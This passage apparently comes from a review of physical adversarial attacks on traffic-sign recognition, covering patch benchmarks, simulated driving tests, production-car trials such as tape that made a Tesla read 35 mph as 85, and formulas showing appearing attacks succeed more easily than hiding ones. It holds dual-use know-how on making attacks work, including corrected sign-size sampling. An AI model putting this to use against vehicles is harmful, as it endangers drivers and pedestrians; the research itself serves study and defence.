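A low success rate can mean that detectors are robust or that the attack is weak. Hingun and colleagues tested the second possibility by trying several variations of the attack. Adding random colour changes or noise while computing the patch made almost no difference. Computing a separate patch for each photograph raised success on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from 5% to 16%, and on YOLOF from 18% to 28%. On DINO, success reached only 2.7%.

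They treat this last attack as an upper limit, since a real attacker can't make a new sticker for every camera frame. But they ran it for only 100 steps to save computing time, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary attack, so a longer run might have done better. Patches computed on the adversarially trained YOLOF also fooled the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN slightly more often (7.0%) than patches computed directly against it (5.1%). A direct attack should normally succeed more often, which suggests that this one had not found the best patch.

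The choice of attack also lowered the headline figures. On the ordinary YOLOF, the reported version of DPatch succeeded on 39% of signs in REAP-S, but RP2 with a different optimiser reached 48%. The main benchmark also limited the attacker to five photographs per sign type. REAP-S allowed 50, and the smallest patch raised miss rates there by 23 to 32 points, about twice as much as in the main version. The two versions also use different sign types, which may explain part of the difference. Hingun and colleagues call for more research before anyone relies on their finding that adversarial training works.

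### Rendered patches and single photographs

REAP's lighting rule gives the whole patch one brightness and one contrast, so it can't reproduce the edge of a shadow or a spot of glare. REAP also doesn't simulate printer errors or blur the patch to match a photograph taken from a moving car. Most of these omissions probably favour the attacker, so real stickers might do worse than the rendered ones.

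Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *AdvScene* that REAP can't show under what conditions a given sticker stops working, because each of its photographs captures a sign from one distance and angle and in one light. They built 3D reconstructions of seven real scenes, three of them with traffic signs, and attached a virtual patch to the object in each. They also printed the same patches and photographed them from matching positions. The table compares how often a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to the printed patch, to a flat overlay adjusted for the viewing angle, and to the 3D version.

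| Distance and angle | Printed | Flat overlay | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All views | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Close up and from a sharp angle, the overlay predicted success in most views, but the printed patch almost never worked. Beyond 3 metres, the overlay underestimated the printed patch's success and the reconstruction overestimated it. The 99.3% overall consistency that Yuan and Zhang report between reconstruction and print therefore hides errors that partly cancel out. The experiment is only an indirect test of REAP, because it used a classifier and did not use REAP's lighting adjustment.

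Yuan and Zhang then used their method to test which parts of an attack help it keep working when the view changes. Patches computed without EOT had almost no success away from the original view. Simulating changes of geometry helped most, while simulating only blur or camera noise barely helped. Penalties for unprintable colours made little difference, but this comparison used only rendered scenes, so printing errors could not affect the colours.

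In 28 reconstructed street scenes from Waymo, a self-driving company, patches on signs lost their effect faster than patches on objects filmed from all sides. Their effect also depended on which way the camera moved, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. Only movement in one direction made the sign more slanted or pushed it towards the edge of the picture.

REAP has no sequences of this kind. A success rate of 28% on single photographs could mean that a sticker hides some signs throughout a car's approach, or that it hides every sign for about a quarter of the approach. In the second case, the car would still have many frames in which to recognise the sign.

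## Does a missed frame make a car miss the stop? Simulated driving

A car acts on a sequence of detections, so the effect of hiding a sign depends on the software between the detector and the brakes. Few academic groups can afford to test that software on a real vehicle, which costs about $250,000 according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the AI in self-driving cars. Researchers mostly use closed-loop simulation instead, in which the simulated car's braking and steering change what its camera sees next. However, according to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), simulators built from recorded drives often don't model most signs and road markings, so they can't detect when a car ignores one.

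### From the detector to the brakes

The *SoK* team also built a test platform with a simulated car of a common design. Its software repeats the first four of these steps 20 times a second and the last one 100 times:

1. The detector looks for a stop sign in the camera frame.
2. A tracker compares any detection with the signs it already has on record. It starts a new record, or track, once the detector has found the sign in 4 frames. It deletes the track only after 40 consecutive frames without a detection.
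3. The software estimates the distance to the sign, either from its apparent size or by looking up the next junction on a map.
4. The planner works out the braking distance at the current speed, assuming a deceleration of 3.4 m/s². When a tracked sign is that close, it slows the car. If the track disappears while the car is slowing, it speeds the car up again.
5. A controller turns the planned speed into throttle and brake commands.

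The tracker uses the sign's earlier positions to predict where it will appear in the next frame, and corrects the prediction if the detector finds the sign. If the detector misses it, the tracker keeps the predicted position, so the planner can still brake for the sign.

One early detection can therefore be enough to make the car brake. At 30 mph, the car travels 27 metres in the two seconds before the tracker drops a sign it no longer detects, and it needs about 26 metres to stop at 3.4 m/s². Once a track exists, a single detection 50 metres from the sign keeps the track active until the car is 23 metres away, when braking has already begun. The car still needs later detections to complete the stop, because braking takes almost four seconds.

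In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), Jia, Lu and colleagues (a different team from the one that attacked YOLO v5 in 2022) calculated that at 30 frames per second, the same two-second rule requires 60 misses in a row. They concluded that even a 98% success rate per frame is not enough. If misses were independent, an attack with that rate would cause all 60 misses only about 30% of the time.

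However, that calculation covers erasing an existing track. A sticker is on the sign for the whole approach, so it can also prevent the track from forming. If the detector misses the sign in 80% of frames, again independently, the chance that it finds the sign in any given four consecutive frames is about 1 in 600. The 98% threshold therefore applies to patterns that work only at close range, after the tracker has recorded the sign, and is too strict for a pattern that works as soon as the sign becomes detectable.

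### Where braking has to begin

A car travelling at speed $v$ and slowing at a constant rate $a$ stops within

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a car needs about 30 metres to stop with moderate braking at 3 m/s² and about 13 metres with hard braking at 7 m/s². These distances are calculated rather than measured, and they leave out processing time. Waiting for four frames at 20 frames per second adds nearly 3 metres.

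Eykholt's team began its 2018 videos of the RP2 signs 30 feet (9.1 metres) away, so they cover only distances too short for a car at 30 mph to stop, even with hard braking. A car that first detected the sign at 9.1 metres could stop in time from about 25 mph with hard braking, or about 17 mph with moderate braking. The videos therefore can't show whether a car at 30 mph would have stopped. They also don't show that the attack would have failed, since the patterns might have hidden the sign from 30 metres too.

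### The first closed-loop tests

*SoK* tested three attacks on its simulated car: ShapeShifter on Faster R-CNN, RP2 on YOLO v2, and the hiding attack by Zhao's team on YOLO v3. The car drove towards a stop sign at 10 to 30 mph in different light and weather. RP2 and Zhao's attack never made the car cross the stop line. ShapeShifter succeeded only at 10 mph and in two of the three versions of the driving software. At 25 mph, it hid the sign in every frame within 10 metres and in 88% of frames within 20 metres, but the car still stopped every time.

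The tracker's two-second limit explains why speed mattered. At 10 mph the car covers 9 metres in two seconds and needs 3 metres to stop, so an attacker can erase the track by hiding the sign from 12 metres to 3 metres away. At 25 mph, the attacker would need to hide it from about 41 metres to 18 metres away, where ShapeShifter was much less effective.

All of these stopping results are simulated. To check the simulator, the team printed the ShapeShifter sign, drove past it 20 times at 10 mph, and compared the detector's confidence with its confidence in the simulation. The average correlation of 0.75 is encouraging, but confidence often rises as any sign gets closer, so part of the correlation would appear even if the simulator reproduced the pattern badly.

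### Measured detections in a simulated car

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) combined physical measurements with simulated driving. The researchers reproduced RP2 and the 2022 attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, and obtained sign images from Zhao's team. They printed the signs at full size, placed them beside a road and filmed them with a phone on sunny days. The phone moved along the lane, as a car would, instead of straight towards the sign. They divided the approach, from 45 metres to 4 metres away, into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each one.

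Everything after detection was simulated. The SVL simulator supplied the sign's exact position, and the program randomly deleted detections at the miss rate measured for that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo, and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

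The team tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. None caused a violation, although RP2 had an average frame success rate of 71.2% on YOLO v2. The team attributed this to the tracker always recording the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

The detection rates suggest an additional explanation:

| Distance | YOLO v2, clean sign | YOLO v2, RP2 sign | YOLO v5, clean sign | YOLO v5, 2022 attack |
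|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% miss rate is an average over the nine ranges. The clean sign's average was 66.4%, so the RP2 pattern added only about 5 percentage points. Beyond 10 metres, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. This case is therefore weak evidence on whether tracking can defeat a strong attack, because the pattern had almost no effect at the distances that mattered.

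YOLO v5 is a better test. The pattern cut its detection rate from 89.4% to 48.4% at 25 to 30 metres. But at 35 mph the car had to start braking about 20 metres from the sign, and over the 5 metres before that point YOLO v5 still detected the sign in 88.2% of frames. The car covers those 5 metres in about six frames, which is usually enough for four detections in a row.

### Two corrections to the attacks

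Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two omissions in how earlier researchers had computed their patterns.

One was the mix of sign sizes. In Expectation over Transformation (EOT), earlier attacks sampled the sign's width in pixels evenly from a range, but a car at steady speed records many more frames in which the sign is small. A sign of real width $L$ that appears $s$ pixels wide is at a distance of $Lf/s$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car starts at distance $D_0$, drives at speed $v$ and records $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames it has recorded by then is

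$$F = \frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0 - \frac{Lf}{s}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign grows from 25 to 50 pixels wide as the car approaches from about 30 to 15 metres away, and from 50 to 100 pixels wide from about 15 to 8 metres. The farther stretch is twice as long and produces twice as many frames, but sampling pixel widths evenly gives it half as many examples as the nearer one. The corrected attack therefore samples each width $s$ with probability proportional to $1/s^2$.

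The other omission was a model of the car's motion and software. Hiding a stop sign has little effect once the car is within its minimum braking distance, because the car can no longer stop before the line. It has no effect when the car is too far away for the detector to find even a clean sign. Wang's team therefore limited the sign sizes to those that appear between these two distances.

RP2 patterns computed entirely in simulation worked at different distances depending on the range of sign sizes they were computed for. A pattern computed for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide succeeded in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres, but in no more than 6.1% in any distance range between 5 and 20 metres. A pattern computed for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide succeeded in 6.7% of frames at 4 to 5 metres and 81.1% at 15 to 20 metres.

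The team then printed new signs, measured detection rates on the road again and reran the driving simulation. The table shows the share of runs in which the car crossed the line.

| Attack and speed | Original | Corrected sizes | Corrected range | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 2022 attack on YOLO v3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 2022 attack on YOLO v3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
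| 2022 attack on YOLO v5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2022 attack on YOLO v5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 2022 attack on YOLO v5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

With both corrections, violations rose from zero to an average of about 70%. The 10% result also required a total variation penalty, without which the car always stopped. Unlike with ShapeShifter, higher speeds helped the attacker, because the new patterns worked best from far away. On YOLO v5, the pattern with both corrections succeeded in 93.4% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but only 4.3% at 10 to 15 metres. At 25 mph, the car could still brake after detecting the sign at the shorter distance.

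The average leaves out speeds at which the car also ran past a clean sign (30 and 35 mph for YOLO v2, 35 mph for YOLO v3). Leaving them out makes the comparison right, but it conflicts with the paper's earlier results table, which lists no violations with a clean sign at any speed.

The ten runs for each result all reuse one set of measured detection rates, so they are not ten separate tests of a printed sign. The simulation also deletes detections independently, whereas real misses tend to come in streaks because neighbouring frames look alike. Long streaks of misses would help to erase a track, but long streaks of detections would help to create one, so this simplification could have raised or lowered the violation rates. The attacks were also white-box, and Wang and colleagues say the effect on a real driving system remains unclear.

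### How much depends on the rest of the car

The finding that the original attacks never caused a violation also depends on how hard the car brakes. The braking distances in the main test correspond to about 6 m/s². When Wang's team reduced the braking to 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, the uncorrected attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Apollo's tracker deletes a sign after only 6 missed frames, and Autoware's after only 5. But stopping from 35 mph at 3.4 m/s² takes about 36 metres, and at 35 to 40 metres YOLO v5 detected even the clean sign in only a quarter of frames. The paper doesn't report a clean-sign result for this setting, so the detector's limited range may have caused some of the violations.

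Even without corrections, a patterned T-shirt designed to hide its wearer from detectors led to collisions with pedestrians in an average of 47% of simulated runs with the same pipeline. With both corrections, the figure rose to 82%. The original pattern already worked well at 20 to 35 metres on two of the three detectors, which supports the team's emphasis on distance.

A simpler car is easier to affect. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered a stop sign in the CARLA simulator using patterns inspired by published attacks. Their car drove at 85 km/h and braked with constant force once the detector's confidence passed a threshold. The paper describes no tracker. The car stopped about 4 metres before a clean sign but 10 metres past an altered one. If the braking was the same, the attack delayed it by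 only about 0.6 seconds. When the team made the braking force depend on speed and distance, the car stopped 7 metres before the altered sign.

Other parts of the driving software can also overrule a fooled network. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used CARLA to test patches against three complete driving programs from a public competition. The patches were designed to stop or steer the car, not to alter its reading of a sign. Patches that stopped the car often worked across programs, but those meant to steer it could also be counteracted by the steering controller and rules based on GPS. Two programs ignore the network's planned path if it points too far from the next GPS target. This rule does not protect against a hidden stop sign, because the route is the same whether or not the car stops.

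Tracking has the opposite effect on appearing attacks, because a few detections in a row create a track that lasts through many missed detections. Ma and colleagues tested this in CARLA with the *SoK* platform, using ten runs per attack. Their disguised stop signs made the car stop every time, while the older designs, including Zhao's, never did. Ma's team attributed the difference to the distance at which each attack works. In a separate test with printed posters and YOLO v3, Zhao's pattern worked from only about 15 metres away, compared with 30 metres for the new design.

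*Dynamic Deception* (2026), which studies pedestrians whose clothing a car may mistake for a stop sign, also separates detections from driving behaviour. It counts an attack as a system-level success only if the car stops completely because of the false sign, not because it detected the pedestrians.

Even the two-second memory in these simulations is short compared with that of many production cars. Wang and colleagues later found that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it.

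## Tests on production cars

Because carmakers keep their sign-recognition software closed, tests on production cars are transfer attacks. Researchers drive a car past an altered sign and note what the car displays or does.

### Single cars, 2019 to 2024

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman International described what they believed to be the first successful attack on a production car. They trained classifiers on German speed limit signs and used Expectation over Transformation (EOT) to compute grey patterns that made a classifier read one limit as another. To avoid printing hundreds of signs, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away. About 100 fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of views, and the team chose by hand which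 of these to print at full size.

The team then drove a car around a test track at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of its sign-recognition system. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The signs were hand-picked, so this rate doesn't show how often an ordinary pattern transfers. The rate also depends on what the team counted as a success. They included cases where the recognition system froze for about a minute, but not cases where it showed nothing, which a test of hiding attacks would have counted.

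In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported tests on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. Stickers developed on McAfee's own classifier made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The camera still misread the sign after the researchers had reduced the stickers to a short strip of black tape. According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), the tape worked in 25 of 43 trials (58%). If the driver then switched on cruise control, the car accelerated towards 85 mph. In the demonstration, the driver braked at about 50 mph. These tests showed a misread sign changing the car's speed, whereas Morgulis and colleagues had recorded only the recognition system's output.

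Mobileye did not accept that this was an attack. In MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, a spokesperson suggested that the altered sign would also fool a person into reading 85, and added that autonomous cars would supplement their cameras with other data, such as crowdsourced maps. But McAfee wrote that many people who saw the sign did not notice the tape. Neither company cited a survey. Even a driver who misread the digits would probably doubt an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road, but the cruise control did not check whether the limit was plausible.

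Tesla and Mobileye told McAfee that they had no current plans to fix the cars already on the road. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem. McAfee could not fool a 2020 car that had the latest camera, but said its testing of that car was very limited.

Two later papers also tested one car each. Jia and colleagues reported in 2022 that a hiding attack and an attack meant to cause any wrong label both fooled an unnamed new 2021 car model. In 2024, Sato and colleagues tried an appearing attack on one Tesla model, using pictures from a text-to-image model. Both teams confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack only once.

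### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang and colleagues examined whether published attacks work on popular cars in general. They chose the three hiding attacks whose printed patterns had already transferred to other detectors: the 2018 version of RP2, the hidden-layer attack by Zhao's team, and Jia's 2022 attack. None had public code, so Wang's team rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original researchers.

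The researchers tested the rebuilt attacks on the original target models at the original distances. RP2 succeeded in 60.5% of frames, compared with 63.5% in the original paper. Jia's attack succeeded in 98.7%, compared with 98.8%, and Zhao's in 84.5%, compared with 60.5%. The failures on real cars are therefore unlikely to be because the attacks were poorly reproduced.

The team computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, which gave 12 altered signs. They borrowed or rented four cars from a list of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and the Hyundai Tucson from 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four they tested and called the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognised only stop signs, C2 recognised both kinds, and C3 and C4 only speed limits.

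The researchers drove each car past each clean or altered sign three times, starting about 50 metres away. They drove at 5 mph, the maximum allowed on the roof of the car park where they tested. They ran all the tests on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to confirm that the brightness stayed within a narrow range.

The researchers judged success by the car's display. A hiding attack on a stop sign succeeded if the display did not show the sign before the car passed it. These cars show a new speed limit only once they are halfway past the sign, where the limit begins to apply, so a hiding attack on a speed-limit sign succeeded if no limit appeared as the car passed.

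Wang and colleagues estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high for a minimum because it includes all sales of five brands, and the team tested only four of them. Removing the untested brand would leave between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. Even this lower range holds only if every car of a brand uses the same software as the tested model.

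### Two successes in thirty

All four cars recognised the clean signs every time. The table shows how many of the three runs succeeded for each altered sign.

| Attack | Surrogate | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, 25 mph | C3, 25 mph | C4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao's attack | YOLO v5 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
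| Zhao's attack | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jia's attack | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jia's attack | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, both on C2's stop-sign function. Jia's attack fooled none of the four cars, although it reportedly had the best transfer rate and had fooled a production car in 2022.

Wang and colleagues compare the overall success rate of 6.67% with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the three original papers. The drop is real, but the two figures measure different things. The original rates are shares of video frames. RP2's 18.9%, for example, is the share of outdoor frames in which its stickers hid a stop sign from Faster R-CNN. The 6.67% is the share of combinations in which the sign never appeared on the car's display during the whole approach. This rate also depends on the mix of signs tested, since 2 of 12 stop-sign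 combinations (17%) and none of the 18 speed-limit combinations succeeded.

Three runs can't rule out an attack that works occasionally. A pattern that succeeded on 30% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The team said that testing one car took more than two hours, and that thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten, long enough for the light to change completely. They also thought more runs were unlikely to change the results, because each approach gives the car many chances to detect the sign and the three runs always agreed.

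Maps are unlikely to explain the failures, because the team had put up the signs temporarily on a roof and no map could have contained them.

### A sign shown for one second

While looking for the cause of the failures, Wang's team found that most of the cars stored the signs they detected. The team parked each car, held a clean sign in front of it for 1 or 3 seconds, and took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past where the sign had been.

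C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there after it was removed. C2 kept showing the stop sign until it had passed the spot where the sign had been, and all three cars displayed the speed limit when they passed that spot. This happened in every run, even when the sign had been shown for only one second and a minute had gone by since, whereas C1 never did it.

Wang and colleagues use the term spatial memorisation for keeping a detected sign in memory until the car has passed its position. The trackers in the simulated-driving experiments instead delete a sign after a few seconds without a detection. Because the cars were parked, the test measured the effect of time separately from distance, and a minute without a detection did not erase the sign. The result for C1 is less precise because the shortest wait was 20 seconds, so C1 may still keep a sign for a few seconds, as a tracker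 does.

This kind of memory is useful because drivers need to know the current speed limit after the sign has left the camera's view. It also means that a single detection can defeat a hiding attack, even if the pattern hides the sign for the rest of the approach.

### From frame rates to the whole approach

Frame success rates average over the whole approach, so they can't show this effect. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that fails in every frame of one half of the approach and succeeds in every frame of the other, for a frame success rate of 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern never succeeds at system level, because the car stores the real sign during the half in which the attack fails. An appearing attack always succeeds, because the car stores the false sign during the half in which the attack works.

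They generalised this into two formulas. Suppose a car can detect a clean sign from distance $d$, drives at speed $v$, and needs to see a sign for time $t$ to store it. During that time it covers a distance $vt$, so the approach contains

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

segments in which it could store the sign. Let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in segment $j$. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, and if the segments are independent, the chance of that is the product of the rates:

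$$P_{\text{hide}} = f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_m$$

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. The chance of failure in segment $j$ is $1-f_j$, so

$$P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\dots(1-f_m)$$

With five segments and the same rate in each, the results are:

| Success rate in each segment | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
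| 80% | 32.8% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 77.4% | over 99.99% |

At 80%, hiding works on about one approach in three, while appearing almost never fails.

Researchers usually measure success over fixed ranges, such as every 5 metres, and these rarely match the distance $vt$. If there are $n$ equal ranges, each contains $m/n$ segments, so Wang and colleagues raise the rate for each range to that power:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1-f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

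Here $f_i$ is the measured frame success rate in range $i$, for whichever kind of attack the formula describes.

Speed has a large effect in these formulas. Suppose a car detects signs from 30 metres, needs one second to store them, and faces a hiding attack with a success rate of 80% throughout. The attack succeeds about 61% of the time at 30 mph, when the approach contains just over two segments, but about 5% of the time at 5 mph, when it contains about 13. By the team's formula, the slow rooftop test was therefore much harder for hiding attacks than normal driving would be.

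### RP2's weak ranges

Wang and colleagues used the formula to reassess the three hiding attacks under white-box conditions. They printed the patterns and measured the share of frames in which each hid a stop sign from the detector it was computed for.

| Distance | RP2 on YOLO v2 | Zhao's attack on YOLO v3 | Jia's attack on YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
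| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average by frame | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| System level | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign from the detector in more than half of the frames on average, but in only 10% of the frames taken 5 to 10 metres from the sign. A car that stores the signs it detects would almost certainly have stored this one by the time it reached the sign.

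The 6.6% is an average over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and 20 values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second. The team had to try many values of $t$ because its parking test showed only that a car needs at most one second to store a sign. The formula gives RP2 about 20% at 35 mph and $t = 1$ second, but about 1% at 25 mph and half a second. Multiplying the six rates in the table, which treats each 5-metre range as one segment, gives 0.65%.

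RP2's frame average also overstates the attack's effect. Its rates match the miss rates from the 2023 study of simulated driving, in which YOLO v2 missed even clean stop signs beyond 20 metres. Without the two ranges beyond that distance, RP2's average falls from 56.8% to 35.3%. The system-level result barely changes, because it is a product and the rates for those two ranges are close to 1. In this respect the product is a better measure than the average, since ranges in which the detector fails anyway can't make up for ranges in which the attack fails.

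The formula counts a detection 5 metres from a stop sign as a failure of the hiding attack. That is correct for a dashboard warning, but not for a car travelling at 30 mph, which cannot stop in 5 metres. Zhao's pattern hid the sign in at least 99.2% of frames beyond 15 metres, where such a car would still have room to brake. The 45.1% figure could therefore understate the danger to a car that brakes by itself, although the table gives no clean-sign rates for YOLO v3, so the detector may have missed some of those distant signs even without the pattern.

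### Why appearing is easier than hiding

If a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same success rate in every segment, the appearing attack succeeds at least as often at system level, because it has to work in only one segment of the approach while the hiding attack has to work in all of them.

Wang's team compared the hiding and appearing attacks from Zhao's paper. The white-box hiding attack was about three times as successful as the appearing attack when measured by frame, but at system level the success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. When the team transferred the patterns to six other detectors, the system-level rates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

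Some design improvements also matter less under the system-level formulas. When Wang and colleagues added the nested pattern from Zhao's team to RP2's appearing attack, the average frame success rate rose from below 70% to above 80%. The system-level rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because one range with a high frame success rate had nearly always been enough for the attack to succeed.

These are calculated rates for a sign reaching the car's memory, however late. Because the car remembers signs, it is easy to make its display show a false one, but the car may still detect that sign too late to brake. This happened with Zhao's pattern in the simulated drives by Ma and colleagues.

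Because of the same memory, a defence against hiding attacks needs to restore detection in only one segment, while a defence against appearing attacks has to block the false sign in all of them.

For attacks that change one sign into another, the outcome depends on whether the car keeps its first reading of a sign or replaces it with each new one, which Wang's team did not test. If the car keeps its first reading, the pattern has to work from far away. If each new reading replaces the last, a speed limit pattern has to work just before the car passes the sign. A misread stop sign is more complicated because the display could switch between the right sign and the wrong one during the approach.

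### Does memory explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason why the hiding attacks failed on real cars. To support this, they ran the three attacks on six detectors not used to compute the attacks. The average frame success rate was 39.1%, but the system-level formula gave 12.6%, which they consider similar to the rate on the four cars.

The 12.6% is for speeds of 25 to 35 mph, but the cars drove at 5 mph, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. With the same average rates by distance, the formula gives a success rate far below 1% at 5 mph, even if a car needs a full second to store a sign. At that speed, a moderately good pattern and a useless one would both fail nearly every time, so it is impossible to tell from the 28 failures which kind the team had printed.

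The results for individual cars don't fit the memory explanation either. All six stop-sign patterns failed on C1, even though it showed no lasting memory. Two patterns succeeded in every run on C2, which does store stop signs.

The team's scoring rule makes C1 a less decisive exception. A hiding attack on a stop sign failed if the sign appeared on the display at any point before the car passed, so even a brief detection by C1 counted as a failure, much as it would on a car that memorises signs. The failures on C1 show that an attack can fail without spatial memorisation, but they could have come from a few short detections.

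C2 provides better evidence of the role of transfer. Its memory was the same for all six stop-sign patterns, but only two of them worked. RP2 worked when the team computed it on Faster R-CNN and failed when they computed it on YOLO v5, while Zhao's attack did the reverse. Memory can turn an attack's partial failure into a complete one, but it can't explain why one pattern hides a sign from this car better than another. That difference must come from how well each pattern transferred to C2's detector.

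The two successful patterns must also have transferred very well, since they succeeded on all six approaches. If C2 detects a clean stop sign from 30 metres, it had about 13 seconds at 5 mph to detect the altered one. If the approach is divided into one-second segments, a pattern would need a success rate of about 95% in each segment to keep the sign off the display on even half of the approaches.

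It is unknown why C2's stop-sign function was so easy to fool. Wang and colleagues suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that new detector designs take a long time to reach production cars. The first explanation is plausible, since a higher confidence threshold reduces false alarms but also makes real signs easier to hide. The same pattern designs had no effect on C2's speed-limit function, which suggests that the weakness is specific to one kind of sign and does not come from the camera.

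Two further tests could show whether memory or poor transfer causes most of the failures. If memory is the main cause, hiding attacks should succeed more often at higher speeds, because the car has less time to store the sign. If the patterns don't affect the detector, speed should make little difference. The team's parking test could measure transfer directly. Holding up an altered sign for one second at each distance, then driving past the empty spot, would show at which distances the car had detected it.

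### What if the segments are not independent?

Multiplying the rates is correct only if success in one segment is independent of success in the next. As a real car approaches a sign, the print, the weather and usually the light stay the same, so a pattern that works at 20 metres is probably more likely than usual to work at 15 metres.

Hiding must work in every segment of an approach, while appearing must work in only one. If there are five independent segments with an average success rate of 80%, hiding succeeds on 33% of approaches and appearing on 99.97%. But the light might suit the pattern on half of all days, making it work in every segment, and leave it a 60% chance in each segment on the other half. The average would still be 80%, but hiding would succeed on about 54% of approaches and appearing on 99.5%. If the segments always succeed or fail together, both attacks succeed on 80%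 of approaches.

Dependence between segments can also make hiding less likely to succeed. If a reflection spoils the pattern in exactly one of the five segments on every approach, the average success rate per segment is again 80%, but hiding attacks always fail while appearing attacks always succeed.

Positive correlation between segments would therefore make the published system-level rates for hiding too low. But an attack can't succeed in all segments more often than it succeeds in the segment where it does worst. If each 5-metre range counts as one segment, RP2 can't exceed 10% on YOLO v2, however strongly the ranges are correlated. The general result that appearing is at least as easy as hiding still holds, since it doesn't assume that the segments are independent.

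A similar problem arises within a single segment, because the formula uses the share of frames in which the sign stays hidden as the chance that the car fails to store it. At 20 frames per second, a share of 80% leaves four detections per second. Hiding then fails in every such segment if four scattered detections are enough for the car to store the sign, but it nearly always succeeds if the car requires many detections in a row. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the rule, so the system-level rates are better for comparing attacks than for predicting what a particular car will do.

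### Appearing attacks on two more cars

According to the formulas, appearing attacks should work well on production cars, and Ma and colleagues reported in November 2025 that theirs did. They tested disguised signs, made with a text-to-image model, on cars from two leading brands. They targeted a 5 km/h speed limit sign and, on one of the cars, also a "Children Crossing" sign. They didn't make stop signs the main target because one of the cars doesn't recognise them.

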